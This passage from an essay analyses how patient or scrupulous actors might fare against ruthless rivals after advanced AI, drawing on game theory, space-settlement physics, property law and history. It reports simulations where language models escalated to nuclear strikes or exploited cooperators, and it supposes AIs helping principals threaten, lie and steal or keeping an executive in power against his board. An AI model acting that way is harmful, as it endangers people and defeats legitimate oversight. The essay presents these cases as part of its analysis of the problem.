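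Missiles could correct their course as they approached. But even at 90% of the speed of light, they would arrive more than 250,000 years after the light from their launch, and a defender who spotted them would only have to push them slightly off course. An invasion fleet would have to brake for thousands of years with its exhaust pointing at the defenders.

Millidge concludes that a prepared defender would use far fewer resources than an attacker. But to prepare, the defender would have to take its stars apart for fuel and scatter its population, giving up the dense clusters of computers that make the fastest thinking possible. Clara would have to stay prepared in this way for as long as she had a dangerous neighbour, even if no war ever came.

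In *War in space*, Wiblin infers from Millidge's analysis that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it, so a land grab lasting a few million years would permanently settle who owns what in the universe. Wiblin adds no independent evidence about the physics. Forethought draws a similar conclusion about star systems and argues that the final distribution would depend heavily on the initial one, even if owners later traded their systems or gave them away.

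The case for defence is weakest between star systems in the same galaxy. An attacker's information about a neighbouring star is only years or centuries old, and Millidge thinks defenders there have just a small advantage. If Clara and a power maximiser both started from Earth, they would probably hold neighbouring stars long before either filled a galaxy.

It also matters whether an attacker wants to capture a system or destroy it. Hanson thinks capture would rarely gain an attacker more than it used up, but that long-distance weapons of destruction might be within an attacker's means. Sandberg assumes that claims are safe because a defender could destroy its own resources before an invader got them. That threat would deter an attacker that wanted to use the resources, such as a paper-clip maker, but not one that wanted them destroyed.

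A commenter on Carlsmith's talk saw about an 80% chance that defence has the advantage, in the sense that whoever reaches resources first can hold them with little effort. The commenter reasoned that sending anything across space quickly takes a lot of resources, so devoting a small share to defence would be effective. They also had doubts, because the most efficient structures might be too large to dodge attacks and attackers might be able to set off chain reactions in stars. From the 80% estimate, the commenter inferred that letting power maximisers compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value.

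The commenter also gave about a 40% chance that someone could trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state that would spread and destroy everything it reached. They left this out of the 80% because it would bring nobody any resources. These numbers are one person's judgement, and Carlsmith is surprised at how confident people are about the subject. The 20% figure counts only what Clara might lose after claiming a site, not what she might burn on the way there.

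### How the physical questions fit together

If attackers need few resources to take settled star systems, arriving first is worth little, and the speed of Clara's probes matters much less. She would have to build weapons as fast as her rival did, with little hope of a treaty if the rival simply liked having weapons.

If defenders can hold what they claim, the outcome depends on how far a probe can travel without stopping. Sandberg finds that the danger from dust rises sharply with distance. A few probes are enough up to a certain range, but beyond it the number a group must launch for one to survive grows exponentially. If that range is longer than the gaps between galaxies, settlers can cross the universe in a few long flights. Selection would then have few generations to work on, and settlers would burn the resources of few places along the way. If the range is only tens of light-years,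 the race will look more like Hanson's, with a new contest at every stop.

Nobody knows this range, because it depends on the probes' design and on how many large dust grains lie in their way. Sandberg cites evidence that there may be more large grains than older models assumed. That would favour heavier probes, shorter flights, or both.

Clara would have her best chance if flights were long and no probe could exceed a certain speed. If she and her rival launched together, they would reach most places at nearly the same time, and small accidents would decide who got which galaxy. But the richer one could still send more probes, and the first to launch could keep that lead to the edge of the reachable universe.

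## Threats, recklessness and scruples

Clara can match a rival's saving and investments, and perhaps the speed of its probes, but she may still lose to a rival who does things she won't. A rival might threaten to destroy what both of them want, run risks she considers reckless, lie and steal, or attack people she has to protect. An intent-aligned AI will help its principal do any of this.

### Threats that a majority can't copy

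In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano considers an actor with 1% of all resources that threatens to destroy everything unless it receives half. The holders of the other 99% keep 50% if they give in, but lose everything if they refuse and the actor carries out its threat. Giving in therefore looks better to them if they think the chance that it would do so is above about 49%.

The majority can't copy Bruno's threat because they have more to lose. By binding himself to it, Bruno risks his 1% for a chance to end up with 50%, which is worth doing if there is more than a 2% chance that they will give in. If they demanded his 1% in the same way, they would be risking their 99% to end up with 100%, which is worth doing only if they are more than 99% sure that he will give in.

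But giving in encourages more threats. If three small actors each took half of what the majority held at the time, the majority would be left with about an eighth. The majority would do better to make it known in advance that they never give in, since Bruno would then have no reason to threaten them. They could hand the decision to an AI that they can't overrule, just as Bruno earlier gave his output decisions to an aggressive agent. This commitment works only if Bruno learns of it before he commits himself to carrying out his threat. If both sides commit before learning what the other has done, everybody loses everything. The commitment also fails against someone who would enjoy the destruction.

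Retaliation can't deter someone who is already prepared to destroy himself, but it can deter smaller threats. If Bruno threatens to wreck Clara's port, she can promise to wreck two of his. A power maximiser should be easy to deter this way, because resources are all it wants.

Broad delegation may make threats more credible. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them.

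Most threats are less drastic, and the parties deal with each other again afterwards. Game theorists study such dealings with the repeated *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate. With commonly used payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, he gets 0 and the other gets 5. William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies that let a player extort, for example by ensuring that his gain above 1 is three times the other player's. The victim's best response to a fixed strategy of this kind is to cooperate every time.

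Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, looked for strategies that make extortion backfire. Against these "unbending" strategies, the extortioner earns less the more he demands. The table uses one that always leaves its user's payoff short of 3 by twice as much as the opponent's.

| | Extortioner's average per round | Other player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Both simply cooperate | 3 | 3 |
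| Other player gives in | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Other player is unbending | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Both extort | 1 | 1 |

An extortioner who wants the highest payoff should therefore offer an unbending player an equal split. But until he does, the unbending player earns less than she would by giving in, so she must be able to hold out longer than he can. In experiments that Chen and Fu describe, people often refused to cooperate with computer extortioners. The computers still outscored them, but their own payoffs were far lower as a result.

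AI systems may resist threats too. Payne had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply, and no model ever accommodated its opponent or withdrew, even under acute pressure. However, models' answers about escalation are unstable. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models each question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the questions about escalation. An intent-aligned AI's willingness to back down would also depend on its principal, so these results are better evidence about how AI advisers behave by default than about how Clara's would behave.

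### When aggression stops paying

The *hawk-dove game* models fights over a prize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) traces it to the biologists Maynard Smith and Price. A hawk attacks and keeps fighting until it gets hurt or its opponent backs down. A dove retreats from a hawk and shares the prize with another dove. If the prize is worth $V$ and an injury lowers a player's payoff by $C$, two hawks each expect $(V-C)/2$, since each has an even chance of winning or getting hurt.

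Suppose the prize is worth $20 million and an injury costs $50 million. The average payoffs depend on how many hawks there are.

| Share of hawks | Hawk's average payoff ($ million) | Dove's average payoff ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.7 | 9.9 |
| 20% | 13 | 8 |
| 40% | 6 | 6 |
| 60% | −1 | 4 |
| 100% | −15 | 0 |

A rare hawk earns twice as much as a dove because it almost always meets doves. As hawks spread, they meet one another more often, and their advantage disappears when they make up $V/C$ of the population, which is 40% here. Doves do better above 40%, so the population settles at that share of hawks.

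*Limited Cognitive Abilities and Dominance Hierarchy* (2021) gives the average payoff at that point as $(1-V/C)(V/2)$, which here is $6 million, compared with $10 million if everyone were a dove. The hawks now make up a large share of the population, but each earns less than the doves did before the hawks displaced them. Anna, who never fights, also earns less than before, but she survives and earns as much as the hawks do.

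If the prize is worth more than an injury costs, hawks take over completely. With a prize of $60 million, two hawks expect $5 million each, while a dove that meets a hawk gets nothing. Everyone ends up with $5 million on average, although two doves would each get $30 million. A contest over the long-run future might be like this because the prize is so large. But if a war would also ruin the prize, fighting would do more harm and aggression would spread less easily.

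*Evolutionary dynamics of N-person Hawk-Dove games* (2017) finds that the stable share of doves rises with the number of contestants for each prize, because hawks then have more hawks to fight. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* reports that in models where animals can fight in small steps, aggressive strategies do worse than "limited war" if injuries are serious.

The game doesn't link aggression to any particular values. Clara could tell her AI to fight for 40% of prizes and give up the rest. If everybody did the same, the outcome would be just as stable, and neither philanthropists nor expansionists would gain on the other.

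### Why overconfidence can win

Carlsmith suspects that less reflective or cautious actors may have an advantage even when they are making mistakes by their own standards. *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) models how that could happen. Each of two rivals claims a resource if it believes it is the stronger, but it can only estimate the other's strength and may overrate its own. If only one rival claims the resource, it wins without a fight. If both do, they fight, which harms both, and the stronger one gets the resource.

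Suppose the resource is worth $200 and a fight costs each side $100. Rivals' strengths follow a bell curve. Each rival is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate the other's strength, and the error is always one standard deviation of the difference in strength between two rivals. An overconfident rival also overestimates its own strength by that amount. The table shows the average payoff to the rival on the left.

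| | Against an accurate rival | Against an overconfident rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate** | $66 | $33 |
| **Overconfident** | $85 | $52 |

Overconfident actors earn more than accurate ones against both kinds of rival, so overconfidence spreads. They pick up resources that stronger but cautious rivals leave alone, and they don't avoid fights they would win. But once everyone is overconfident, each actor earns $52, compared with $66 if everyone were accurate.

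With errors of this simple kind, overconfidence is the only stable outcome when the resource is worth more than 1.5 times the harm from a fight. When it is worth less than a third of that harm, underconfidence can take over. In between, overconfident and underconfident actors can coexist, and accurate ones can survive only if errors are small. If errors vary continuously, the threshold for overconfidence falls to about 0.7, and to 0.45 if a fight harms winners only a fifth as much as losers.

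The advantage of overconfidence also depends on uncertainty about rivals' strength. If rivals could judge one another's strength perfectly, the weaker one would always give way and nobody would fight. AI that helped rivals judge strength more accurately would therefore shrink this advantage, unless it improved their ability to hide their strength just as much.

The accurate actors in the model lose partly because they claim a resource only if they think they are stronger, however valuable it is. If $200 were at stake and a fight cost $100, a well-advised Clara would sometimes claim the money even when she thought she was slightly weaker, because her rival might not contest the claim. Johnson and Fowler show that overconfident actors behave as if they had calculated such risks, though actually calculating them would take much more thought. Clara's AI can do the calculation, so she can be as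 bold as an overconfident rival without overestimating her strength. But if everyone is equally bold, they will all fight too often.

Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011), in *Fortune Favours the Bold*, simulated wars among 50 states on a grid of 900 provinces. Each state attacked the neighbour it thought it was most likely to beat, provided it put its chances above one half, and took a province if it won. Overconfident states started more wars, often against stronger opponents, and many of them perished. But a few won several wars early on and became hard to stop. Johnson and colleagues compare starting more wars to buying more lottery tickets. By the end, the surviving states typically overrated their own strength, even though overconfidence had destroyed many others.

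The simulation favoured attackers, because several states could attack the same victim but potential victims could not form alliances. Overconfidence also did worse as wars used up more resources. Johnson and colleagues don't claim that overconfidence is still an advantage today. In the historical studies they cite, states lost between a quarter and a half of the wars they started since 1500, and most of those they started since 1945.

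### Gambles that endanger everyone

A reckless actor may know the odds. Suppose a new technology would add one percentage point to Bruno's annual growth but carry a 2% chance each year of ruining him. If 1,000 people took this gamble every year, about 130 would be left after a century. Each would be 2.7 times as rich as a cautious person who started with the same wealth, but together they would have only 36% as much as 1,000 cautious people. If reckless people ruin only themselves, their share of total wealth grows only when the extra growth exceeds the annual risk of ruin.

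Selection doesn't restrain recklessness if the technology would kill everyone, because Clara's caution doesn't protect her from Bruno's gamble. The chance that anyone is still alive after a century is 13%, and in that case Bruno is 2.7 times as rich as Clara. Survivors would see only that recklessness had made Bruno richer. Clara could keep up by taking the same gamble with a technology of her own, but that would roughly double the annual danger to both of them.

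A patient actor would want to stop a reckless one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a system of deterrence in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for dominance in AI. The state that took the risk would then bear more of the consequences. But its rivals would have to notice the bid in time, and their sabotage could start the war they were trying to avoid.

Cautious actors may also become reckless when they are about to lose. In Payne's simulations, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was passive in crises without a deadline and won none of them. When a deadline meant it would soon lose, it became willing to launch a strategic nuclear attack, and it won 75% of those games. Restraint might likewise break down in contests with a known end, such as a final division of unclaimed resources.

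### What scruples cost and what they earn

Someone who refuses on principle to lie, steal or kill gives up any advantage those methods have over the best alternative their principles allow. As with Anna's spending, this matters most when the loss recurs, for example if Bruno steals his rivals' designs every year while Clara pays for her own research. Crawford adds that ruthless fanatics can be a huge threat even without a large following.

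Clara might object to what a strategy does as well as to the method. Carlsmith worries that the most competitive strategy might involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny. If the fastest way to grow were to run millions of digital workers in misery, Clara could preserve her share by copying it, but she would create what she most wanted to prevent. The success of liberal societies is some evidence that decency can be competitive, but Carlsmith points out that this evidence covers only about a century and few of the possible political systems.

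Scruples can also be an advantage, though not in a single meeting between strangers. With the payoffs used earlier, if nine people in ten cooperate, a cooperator averages 2.7 and a defector 4.6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that if people meet at random and those with higher payoffs multiply faster, cooperators dwindle whatever their initial share.

Repeated dealings change this. Suppose each pair plays ten rounds. Some people use *tit-for-tat*, which means cooperating at first and then copying the partner's last move, and the rest always defect. Two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each when they meet, and two defectors earn 10 each. When a defector meets a tit-for-tat player, the defector earns 14 and the tit-for-tat player earns 9. Tit-for-tat earns more on average than defection once about 6% of people use it. If reputations spread, people can treat a stranger's record with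 others as an earlier round, so even one-off deals can reward honesty.

But cooperation has to be conditional. Payne summarises a 2025 tournament in which language models made nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. OpenAI's models cooperated so readily that they failed catastrophically in hostile environments. Google's Gemini exploited cooperators and retaliated against defectors.

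Bruno can copy tit-for-tat without scruples. His AI can keep every promise while honesty benefits him, then break the last and largest one, when nobody will be able to punish him. Clara would keep that promise on principle, so partners should prefer her for the deals with the most at stake, if they can tell the two apart. She could help them by proving that her AI will keep its promises and that she can't change its instructions. Bruno could offer the same proof, but only by giving up the option to betray them.

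### People who need protecting

Anna has a body, a family and patients to protect, whereas a trust that an AI runs purely for growth may have nobody. An engineered plague would endanger her but leave the trust's machines running. Christiano thinks extreme precautions would work, but how much they would handicap her depends on whom she wants to save.

Suppose a sealed shelter costs $1 million per person. Protecting 10,000 people would take a tenth of a $100 billion fortune, but only a ten-thousandth of a $100 trillion one. A rich dynasty that cares only about its own members can therefore protect them with almost no competitive disadvantage. Protecting all eight billion people would cost $8,000 trillion, about twenty times Davidson's estimate of the world's physical capital. So the burden falls mainly on people who care about strangers, unless they find cheaper protection or share the cost.

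Caring about people also gives rivals something to threaten. If Bruno could destroy a city, Clara might give up far more to save it than its buildings and businesses were worth, while a power maximiser would not. But she can threaten a power maximiser's unstaffed factories without putting anybody in danger.

Anna and Clara are most exposed if a small group can prepare in secret and kill everyone else in a single attack. They can't copy a strategy they don't know about, and retaliation would come too late to help them.

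### Beating an opponent and outgrowing everyone else

When an extortioner meets an unbending player, he earns 2.2 and she earns 1.4, but two players who cooperate earn 3 each. If payoffs determine growth and most other people are cooperating, his share of the total shrinks even though he beats his opponent every time. Chen and Fu cite earlier findings that extortioners can succeed in small populations but do poorly in large ones, partly because they earn little from one another.

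When there are only two powers, no others are cooperating and growing faster. A power that extorted the other would receive 61% of their combined earnings instead of half. But it would earn only 2.2, compared with 3 from an equal split, so only a power that wanted dominance would choose extortion, as with refusing to share technology.

Ruthlessness is therefore more dangerous when few independent actors remain, and conquest can reduce their number to that point. In most of the simulations that Johnson and colleagues ran, wars continued until only one state was left.

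## Property rights and legal order as checks on displacement

Bruno, a ruthless rival, threatens Anna mainly because he can take what she has. If courts and police reliably stop him, she keeps her clinics and savings even as his share of total wealth rises. She can also trade with him, for example by buying a vaccine that his laboratories have made cheap.

Suppose a patient actor owns 1 of 100 units of wealth, and that holding stays the same while everyone else's wealth grows a thousandfold, from 99 units to 99,000. The patient actor still has 1 unit, but its share of the total has fallen from 1% to about 0.001%.

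She can still afford whatever machines produce in bulk, probably more easily than before, but she may be able to afford much less of anything in fixed supply. If people keep spending the same fraction of their wealth on coastline, its price rises about a thousandfold, and a fortune that would once have bought 1% of the world's coast buys 0.001%. Hanson's *Seek Peace, Not Values* adds that this loss depends on rivals' tastes, because people who prefer mountains don't bid for sea views. A power maximiser, however, will bid for any land that can hold solar panels, whatever the view.

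Anna's political influence falls as much as her share of wealth if money buys influence, but much less if each adult has one vote. Her ability to protect herself falls the most. If the others spent a thousandth of their wealth on weapons, they would spend about a hundred times her entire fortune. Hanson is not very worried about survival, since modest savings could support many descendants, but only if property rights are secure. Anna's are now secure only if somebody much stronger enforces them.

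### Why the strong might keep the rules

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson compares living among vastly more capable robots to retiring to a foreign country. A pensioner has few skills to sell there, so whether the locals respect her savings should matter more to her than whether they share her values. Someone living among people whose obedient AIs had made them a thousand times richer would be in much the same position. Hanson says this protection depends on the strong using the same law among themselves as with the weak.

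In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi gives a reason why property rights might check displacement. Alaska is worth roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take that property from Alaskans, and they would win any war that followed. He thinks they are mainly deterred because every other owner would wonder who was next, and people would stop working and investing.

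Even slight alarm among Bruno's partners could outweigh what he gains by seizing Anna's property. If he owns 10% of everything and takes her 0.001%, his fortune grows by 0.01%. He loses that gain if the seizure makes his partners nervous enough to cut his growth by 0.01 percentage points for one year. Owning very little therefore protects Anna. If people like her together owned 30%, a coalition of the rich might decide that seizing it was worth the alarm it would cause.

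Governments do sometimes reason this way. Western states froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, and the European Central Bank later warned that confiscating them could put other countries off holding euros. Assadi's evidence is Soviet "War Communism". Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned peasants' crops, and the economy collapsed. But a world war and a civil war were wrecking Russia at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the collapse confiscation caused. The mechanism may also weaken with automation, because peasants sow less when they fear requisition, while a seized robot stays as productive as before. Owners would still be reluctant to build new robots that someone might take.

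Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from the fact that war wastes resources. In one of their examples, two sides are equally likely to win a war that destroys 20% of all resources. Each expects to get 40% of the original total by fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than that. The waste gives them a good reason to avoid war, but a much weaker reason to respect existing property. If one side had a 90% chance of winning the same war, it would expect 72% from fighting and the weaker side would expect 8%. Every settlement that both prefer to fighting would leave the weaker side with between 8% and 28%, even if it owned half of everything when the bargaining started.

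Trade improves the patient actor's position, because each year of peace then produces gains that war would end. Salib and Goldstein, writing about AIs with goals of their own, therefore want to let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. They think a right not to be switched off would do little on its own, since it only moves value from one side to the other and nobody could trust people to honour it as AIs grew stronger.

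Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on the weaker side having something to sell. They suggest that human labour could keep some value even if machines did every job better. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour will still pay an accountant $300 to do them, because her half hour is worth $500. An AI short of computer chips might hire people in the same way, since human labour doesn't require them. If energy were the scarce resource, people would compete for it too, and Salib and Goldstein accept that the argument would then fail. Kulveit's *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026) objects that an AI that can start another copy of itself to do a job gives up only the cost of the copy, so wages could fall to a ten-thousandth of today's minimum even if the theory of comparative advantage held perfectly.

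Anna also has land to rent out, but that gives Bruno little reason to leave her alone, since taking the land would save him the rent. She is better protected by assets that would be lost if he attacked her, such as her skills, her patients' goodwill, or equipment she could wreck before he reached it.

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, describe how rich people might police one another. When one of them cheats on his taxes, the rest pay for a legal system that forces him to stop, partly because they would face the same treatment. This arrangement could keep supporting people whose labour is worth nothing. Trammell and Ho also consider it fragile. The same reasoning could sustain a world in which robot owners expected one another to give to charity every year, but nobody proposes relying on that, because a shock or a renegotiation among the wealthy could end it.

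If every AI is intent-aligned, giving AIs property adds little to anyone's safety. Assadi wants AIs to have a stake in the legal system so that they won't revolt, but an AI that tries to do what Bruno wants doesn't intend to revolt, and would use anything it owned as he wished. AI ownership could instead create permanent competitors, like the trust with no beneficiary that Bruno might set up. Salib and Goldstein would in any case deny AIs a right to copy themselves, because they could quickly outnumber humans.

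### Whose orders the police follow

Economists usually take property rights as given. Kulveit points out that a property right is often a row in a database run by a state or company, and that enforcing it takes force, the ability to monitor people, and an enforcer willing to act independently. Lermen's *On Owning Galaxies* (2026) makes the argument more bluntly against people who expect their AI shares to buy them moons and galaxies. The Aztecs were rich but militarily weak, and the Spanish took their gold.

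Much of Lermen's essay concerns an AI that wants the universe for itself, which intent alignment rules out. But one of its examples becomes stronger under that assumption. If the head of an AI company had made its AI loyal to himself, he might refuse to step down even though the board had the legal right to dismiss him. Rulers have always needed soldiers, clerks and police officers, who could refuse an order or carry it out badly. An intent-aligned security force does what its principal wants, so much depends on whether that principal is an office bound by law or the person who holds it.

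In the comments, the writer Scott Alexander replied that existing ownership could well carry over. Developers already train AI to follow a published specification, and an executive who wanted to replace it with his own whims would need to get the change past his alignment team, shareholders and the government. Alexander thinks the transition might be too quick for anyone to reorganise society, and that the people directing it would mostly be rich and content with the present order. Other commenters doubted that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, would struggle to win over his colleagues. Alexander answered that several of OpenAI's former safety teams had left and founded competitors. Such resistance makes a secret takeover by one person less likely, but it is less reassuring about a company or government whose members act together.

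The state's reasons for protecting people may also weaken. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI which replaces labour reduces society's incentive to care about people and entrenches whoever already has power. Trammell and Ho mention that democracy may have spread after the Industrial Revolution partly because elites needed skilled, literate workers, who could organise and strike. They think this argument may be too fatalistic, since almost every developed country supports people who can't work, especially the elderly. But pensioners vote, and the workers who pay for them expect to be pensioners one day. People who could never again earn anything would depend on others who don't expect to need the same support, and they might also lose the vote.

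Lermen also suggests that the strong might respect only one another's property. Assadi replies that such a line is hard to draw when powerful and weak owners belong to the same organisations and use the same courts. Amazon is far better at coordinating than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet his stock is safe. In wartime, however, governments have found clear lines. The United States seized the American business of the German firm Bayer during the First World War and auctioned it in 1918 for about $5.3 million. American owners had no reason to think they were next, because they weren't German. A coalition of expansionists would want an equally clear criterion, and might use membership of the coalition.

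### Richer, with a shrinking share

Even if the law is perfectly enforced, ownership may become extremely concentrated. Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that labour has so far limited this concentration. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when the rich accumulated capital, returns fell and wages rose. Once robots can use the hammers, that correction stops. Nearly everything would eventually belong to those among the richest at the transition who saved most and invested for long-run returns.

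Trammell and Patel measure inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution. The highest recorded for any country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They think it might settle at around 0.95 if all income came from capital and everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. It would keep rising if people saved at different rates.

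Trammell and Patel's argument also raises a difficulty for Clara, who keeps pace with rivals by copying their investments. Rich investors earn higher returns, partly because fast-growing private companies often accept only large investors. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. If a huge fortune earned 7% and Clara's smaller one earned 5%, hers would grow two percentage points a year more slowly even if she spent nothing. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that AI could reverse this by making it easy to pool small savings.

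*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht 2026) replies that labour's share of income falls to zero only in extreme cases, where machines replace people perfectly in every task or capital accumulates without limit. Fast progress works against unlimited accumulation because it makes last year's chips obsolete, and owners have to earn enough to replace them. This is a strong objection to the forecast about labour, but it does little for Anna's position against Bruno, because in Becker's model the most patient household ends up with all the capital even though accumulation stops.

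Another reply, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dos Capital*, accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but disputes the premises. Trammell and Patel's argument assumes that people keep control of their capital and make sensible decisions about it, and that governments respect property claims of unlimited size. Intent alignment helps a good deal with keeping control and deciding sensibly, but it does nothing to guarantee that governments will respect those claims.

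Millidge doubts that owning today's capital would be enough even in a peaceful transition. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* cites the European aristocracy as the precedent. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began, but they lost their dominance within one or two centuries as wealth moved into factories and railways. A landowner who wanted a stake in everything would have struggled to get one, because much of the growth went to new firms that started with a small loan and then financed themselves.

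Established owners' losses to newcomers compound. If they lose 1% of their share in each round of growth, they have half of their original share after 69 rounds and a hundredth after about 460. Millidge thinks their share of new value in past transitions was probably below 50%, and at 50% they would fall below a hundredth of their original share in seven rounds. They might still get richer, because if the economy grows tenfold while their share halves, they have five times as much as before.

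Millidge expects value to leak to independent AIs, but intent-aligned AIs would work for their principals. As a commenter put it, the aristocrats would have done much better if their share of the industrialists and workers had been devoted to enriching them. Anna's AI would look for the new railways on her behalf, though value could still leak from her to other principals who founded the right company or heard about it sooner. Millidge's warning that managers have more control than shareholders also still applies, in a different form. A company's AI may be perfectly loyal to the chief executive who instructs it, while Anna doesn't get to instruct it because she owns only a thousandth of a per cent of the shares.

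### Who enforced the rules before

The aristocratic example is more complicated than Millidge's summary of it, which commenters immediately disputed. Some noted that heirs of noble families are still rich. Others replied that these heirs are the visible survivors of a class that once made up about 1% of Europe's population, and that most of its descendants don't live on rents.

Secure property rights can protect what owners hold without preserving their share of total wealth. By Thomas Piketty's estimates, farmland made up nearly two thirds of Britain's capital in the early 18th century and makes up less than 2% now. A landowning class that had kept every acre as farmland would have lost almost all of its share of the country's capital, even if its property rights had always been respected. Owners' fortunes also depended heavily on where their land was. The Grosvenor family acquired fields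 outside London through a marriage in 1677, and those fields became Mayfair and Belgravia. The family is still worth around £10 billion.

Landowners dominated the Parliament that protected their property, and they gained from its rules. Between 1604 and 1914 it passed more than 5,200 enclosure acts, which turned common and open fields covering about a fifth of England into private plots. A bill usually needed support from the owners of at least three quarters of the land by value, so a few large owners could outvote a village. Commissioners compensated people who could prove a legal right to the common. Many cottagers who had grazed a cow there by custom got nothing, while the owners collected higher rents. After Parliament extended the vote to poorer men, and later to women, its rules became less favorable to landowners. The top rate of tax on inherited estates rose from 8% in 1894 to 80%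 in 1949.

The removal of the Cherokee from the southeastern United States is a hard case for the idea that joining a legal system protects the weak. By the late 1820s they had a written constitution, a newspaper and commercial farms. Georgia wanted their land, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that the state's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia ignored the ruling, President Jackson didn't enforce it, and the state gave the land to its own citizens by lottery. In 1838 soldiers drove out about 16,000 Cherokee, of whom perhaps 4,000 died.

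Assadi argues that the removal was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because other tribes stopped trusting American promises and the later wars cost more. He blames racist ideology and a government too weak to keep settlers out. But if he is right about the costs, his theory gives less reason to expect protection than it seemed to. The Georgians who won land in the lottery weren't the people who paid for the later wars, so the country's long-run interest in keeping its word didn't restrain them.

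Later the United States took land by creating property rights. The Dawes Act of 1887 divided tribal territory into private family plots, and the government opened much of the "surplus" to settlers. Native American holdings fell from about 138 million acres to 48 million by 1934. Courts sometimes awarded money long afterwards. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million for the Black Hills, which Congress had taken from the Sioux in 1877. The Sioux have left the money untouched because they want the land, and it has grown to over $1 billion.

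Conquerors sometimes let the conquered keep property. Assadi notes that some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule, until 1948. This benefited Britain because ruling through local princes took fewer troops and officials. The Aboriginal Tasmanians had nothing comparable to offer, and Assadi regards their fate in the 19th century as the most plausible case of total expropriation that benefited the conqueror. The difference in technology was extreme, and the British found no central authority to bargain with.

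Revolutions took property on a larger scale, yet old elites sometimes recovered. Alesina and colleagues found in *Persistence Despite Revolutions* that the grandchildren of China's pre-revolutionary elite earn about 16% more than other people, although the Communists had confiscated their families' land. The families could still pass on attitudes toward work and schooling. Such advantages would be worth much less after full automation. A dynasty that lost its capital then would have no obvious way to regain its position, so confiscation would be more frightening and more permanent.

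### Laws that slow winners, and laws that slow savers

The law can protect Anna without protecting everything Bruno has. Antitrust law limits some ways of growing, such as buying competitors or shutting them out. It usually allows a firm to become dominant by selling a better product, so it would hardly restrict someone who simply saved more. It also divides control more than it divides wealth. When the US Supreme Court broke up the oil company Standard Oil in 1911, John D. Rockefeller received shares in all 34 successor companies and became richer as their prices rose.

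Taxes can slow accumulation directly, but their effects on competing savers vary widely. The table uses the earlier case with a 5% return and logarithmic utility, in which Anna spends 3% of her wealth each year, Clara spends 1%, and the power maximiser spends nothing. It leaves out how the government uses the revenue.

| Rule | Anna's growth | Clara's growth | Power maximiser's growth |
|---|---|---|---|
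| No tax | 2% | 4% | 5% |
| 2% tax on all wealth | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| 2% tax on the largest fortune only | 2% | 4% | 3% |
| Tax taking half of all spending | 2% | 4% | 5% |
| Everyone must spend 5% of their wealth a year | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A flat wealth tax slows all three equally, so the gaps between their growth rates remain. To stop the power maximiser from gaining share, the government has to tax it more heavily than others or give the proceeds to people who save them. Trammell and Patel therefore favour a highly progressive tax on capital, applied globally because capital can move. With a threshold set at a certain share of all wealth, the tax would work like the pressures that stop one species of plankton from taking over the ocean. Albrecht objects that as long as labour still matters, taxing capital leaves workers with fewer machines and lowers their wages.

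Some economists prefer to tax consumption because they think inequality in what people consume matters more than inequality in what they own. *Dos Capital* quotes Tom Holden making this argument. A consumption tax would be almost the worst choice for countering selection, because Anna would pay the most relative to her wealth and the power maximiser, which never consumes anything, would pay nothing.

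Trammell and Patel also suggest a minimum spending requirement, which in the table removes the advantage of patience completely. Mowshowitz expects it to cause huge waste and doubts that anyone could define spending. A power maximiser would presumably report its new factories as consumption. American law already has a milder version for private foundations, which must generally pay out about 5% of their assets each year. Clara plans to invest for a century and then build clinics, but under that rule her fund would not grow if her return were 5%.

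English law has restricted patient fortunes for centuries. The traditional *rule against perpetuities* voids a gift unless its final owners are certain to be settled within 21 years of the death of someone alive when it was made. In 1797 the banker Peter Thellusson died and left most of his fortune, around £600,000, to accumulate until every son, grandson and great-grandson then living had died. Contemporaries calculated that it might reach £19 million or more. Parliament restricted such accumulations in 1800. The courts let Thellusson's will stand, but when the trust ended in the 1850s, lawsuits and poor management had left it little larger than when it began.

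Many of these limits have since loosened. South Dakota abolished its rule against perpetuities in 1983, and other American states followed. In England a new private trust can now accumulate income for up to 125 years, whereas a charitable one can normally do so for only 21. At 4% a year, compounded continuously, the private trust could grow about 148-fold and the charitable one 2.3-fold. English law therefore currently gives patient families much more room to accumulate wealth than patient philanthropists. Companies can retain their profits indefinitely, because these limits on accumulation don't apply to them.

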